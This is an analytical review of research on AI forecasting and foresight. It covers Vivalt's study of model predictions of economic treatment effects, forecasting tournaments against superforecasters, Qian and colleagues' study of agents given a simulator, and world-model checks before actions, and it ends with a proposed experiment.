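In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of interventions. She gave them the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked how large each effect would be. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers released after its training data ended. Half of its errors were smaller than 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its average squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the other papers.

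Vivalt took several precautions against leaked answers. The models couldn't search the web, and she excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports. She also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the papers she kept, but remembered some from papers she had excluded. Even after she removed up to half the papers, starting with those a model had predicted best, its forecasts were still more accurate than using the average result of the other papers.

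Her models also estimated their own uncertainty well. For five of the six, 75% to 83% of results fell within a range that should contain 80%. This differs from what Sehwag and colleagues found, perhaps because economic experiments often repeat familiar interventions and have small effects. Vivalt didn't compare the models directly with human forecasters, so her study can't show whether an economist would have done as well.

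These results bear on the view that foresight needs causal knowledge. Observation alone is rarely enough to predict what an intervention will do, but language models are also trained on accounts of experiments and of how people think the world works. They can therefore predict the effects of some interventions without having carried any out, but their predictions may be much less accurate when an intervention is unlike anything in the literature.

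### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide the best protection against leaked answers, because the events haven't happened yet. Tests on past events are less reliable, because a model may have read the outcome in training, or a search engine may return a page updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, concludes that such problems undermine several earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters. Teams of professionals beat teams of bots in all four of Metaculus's quarterly comparisons, which ended in mid-2025, and professionals still led individual bots in May 2026.

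The gap has since narrowed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

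The claim of parity is open to doubt because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical method to compare them with AI forecasts about later events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the question, but the institute itself says the comparison is becoming less reliable.

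Another problem is that forecasters can see the market's current estimate on questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench would have done better by copying that estimate. None had reliably beaten it, though the leading AI system and the superforecasters came close. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect other people's predictions as well as the forecaster's own.

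The tournaments still suggest that reported experience can replace much of one's own. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company accepts that models lack the feel for events that people get from living. He argues that the models make up for this by checking far more evidence. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

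Predicting a policy's effects is a different task from predicting an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won. Forecasting experts expected gradual improvement. Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of a choice, because one event can predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

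### Agents that could try an action first

Qian and colleagues tested whether models would predict the results of their own actions if they had a tool for doing so. They gave nine vision-language models, which take in both images and text, access to a simulator. Before deciding what to do, a model could use the simulator to predict the result of an action.

Four of the tasks involved acting: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a way through a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. In these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. Four other tasks were sets of questions about spatial relations in pictures. For these, a video generator produced the predicted images, and it sometimes made mistakes.

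The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the models had no information about the simulator. In the second, using it was optional, and in the third, they had instructions to simulate every action before taking it. The table shows the models' average success on the four tasks that involved acting, and how often they used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

| Model | No simulator | Optional simulator | Required simulator | Used it when optional |
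|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | Over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use a simulator that exactly copied the environment. Qian and colleagues give the largest fall as 5% in their summary, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. On the picture questions, access to the simulator changed average accuracy by at most one point. Five models used it on fewer than 1% of those questions, and GPT-5 never did.

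Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved on average when the simulator was optional. The reported percentages imply about 680 attempts per model in each condition, so these gains amount to at most a dozen or so extra successes. The models also tried each problem only once, so the gains could be luck. GPT-5 improved most on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, from 6% to 14%. In both tasks a wrong move can be impossible to undo, so we would expect looking ahead to help most there. The other models didn't show the same pattern.

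### Why the simulator rarely helped

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding when and what to simulate, interpreting the result, and acting on it. They examined 60 cases by hand to identify how simulation helped or hurt, then had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o agreed with their main explanation in 82% of the cases they had examined. They estimate that models misused about 15% of the predicted results.

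In tasks that involved acting, models often repeated the same action or kept making new plans without carrying them out. On the picture questions, vague requests produced ambiguous images, which the models then misread. Models also tended to simulate only their first guess. If that guess was wrong, a plausible picture of it could make them more confident in the mistake. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

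Models that used the simulator more often tended to do worse, but a model may simulate more when a problem is hard, so this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures. The researchers interpret repeated use as a sign of uncertainty.

The 15-turn limit on each attempt may explain part of the decline, because in the published procedure a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. When GPT-4o-mini had to use the simulator, it did so about 12 times per attempt, which would leave only two or three turns for real actions. In Qian and colleagues' own data, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 9.3 steps without the simulator to 14.4 when it was required, although they report no meaningful difference between conditions and argue that the number of steps was not a major cause. The required condition is therefore poor evidence that foresight harms an agent with enough turns.

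The study also left out Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which Vivalt tested. Astra's skill at predicting experiments doesn't show that it would use a simulator well, but it may not share GPT-4o's weaknesses.

### Checking the effects before acting

Some developers don't let the agent decide when to simulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes two ways to do this. A system can simulate several possible futures and choose between them, or it can let the agent propose an action and use the world model to check it. Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation required, because each step multiplies the number of sequences to compare.

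*Look Before You Restore* (2026) describes a system that repairs damaged photographs with editing tools. Its world model learned from records of photographs before and after each tool altered them. Before the system uses a tool, the model predicts how much the tool will reduce each kind of damage, how likely it is to help or do serious harm, and how uncertain these predictions are. After the edit, a separate checker decides whether to keep the result or go back to the previous version.

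The second check makes this system much safer, but it works only because a photograph can be restored from a copy. An agent may be unable to undo sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, so it has to rely on the prediction it makes before acting, including its estimate of how likely that prediction is to be wrong.

Researchers can also look for foresight in what an agent writes before it acts. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) presents instructions for identifying which actions an agent considered and whether it rejected any because of a predicted consequence. It also checks whether the agent did what it had decided to do. In one example, an agent looking for soap decides to check the countertop before the sinks, but then goes to a sink. However, an agent's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

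### Lack of foresight or no need for a simulator

The models tend not to use the simulator, perhaps because they lack foresight and fail to recognise when they need it. Or they may already predict most results internally, so an outside simulator adds little.

The second explanation fits some of GPT-5's results. Without the simulator, it did better than any other model on the picture questions and, on average, on the tasks that involved acting. The language model that chose a rhyme before writing the line also shows that a system can prepare for a later step without an outside tool.

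But GPT-5 solved only 6% of the Sokoban puzzles without the simulator, and it used the simulator in only 14% of its attempts when it had the option. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 2% without the simulator and never used it when it could. An ability to solve the puzzles unaided therefore can't explain why these models used the simulator so little. They may still have known what each push would do, since a player can understand every move and fail to find the right sequence.

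To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could invent a game with rules that no model has read about. For example, blue tiles might carry the player two squares forward, and some levers might close a door permanently. The researchers would explain the rules to a model, then give it a series of choices between two actions, exactly one of which leads to a trap. Each choice would involve a single move, so the model would not have to find a long sequence of moves.

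The same model would face these choices in three separate conditions. In the first, it would only predict which action leads to the trap, and in the second, it would only choose an action. In the third, it would choose after seeing the correct result of both actions, without having to ask or use a turn. The table gives the idealised results expected under each of four explanations.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Good choices without help | Good choices with results supplied |
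|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't predict the results | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| It predicts them and uses its predictions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| It can predict them but doesn't do so when choosing | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| It can predict them but can't use predictions to choose | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A real model would probably show a mixture of these patterns. The researchers could then change one rule so that the safe action became the trap. A model that chooses by predicting results should switch on its first attempt, while one that learned a habit during the game should not. The researchers should also compare familiar traps with invented ones. If a model refuses to walk off a cliff but pulls a lever that the rules describe as fatal, it is probably relying on what people have written about cliffs.
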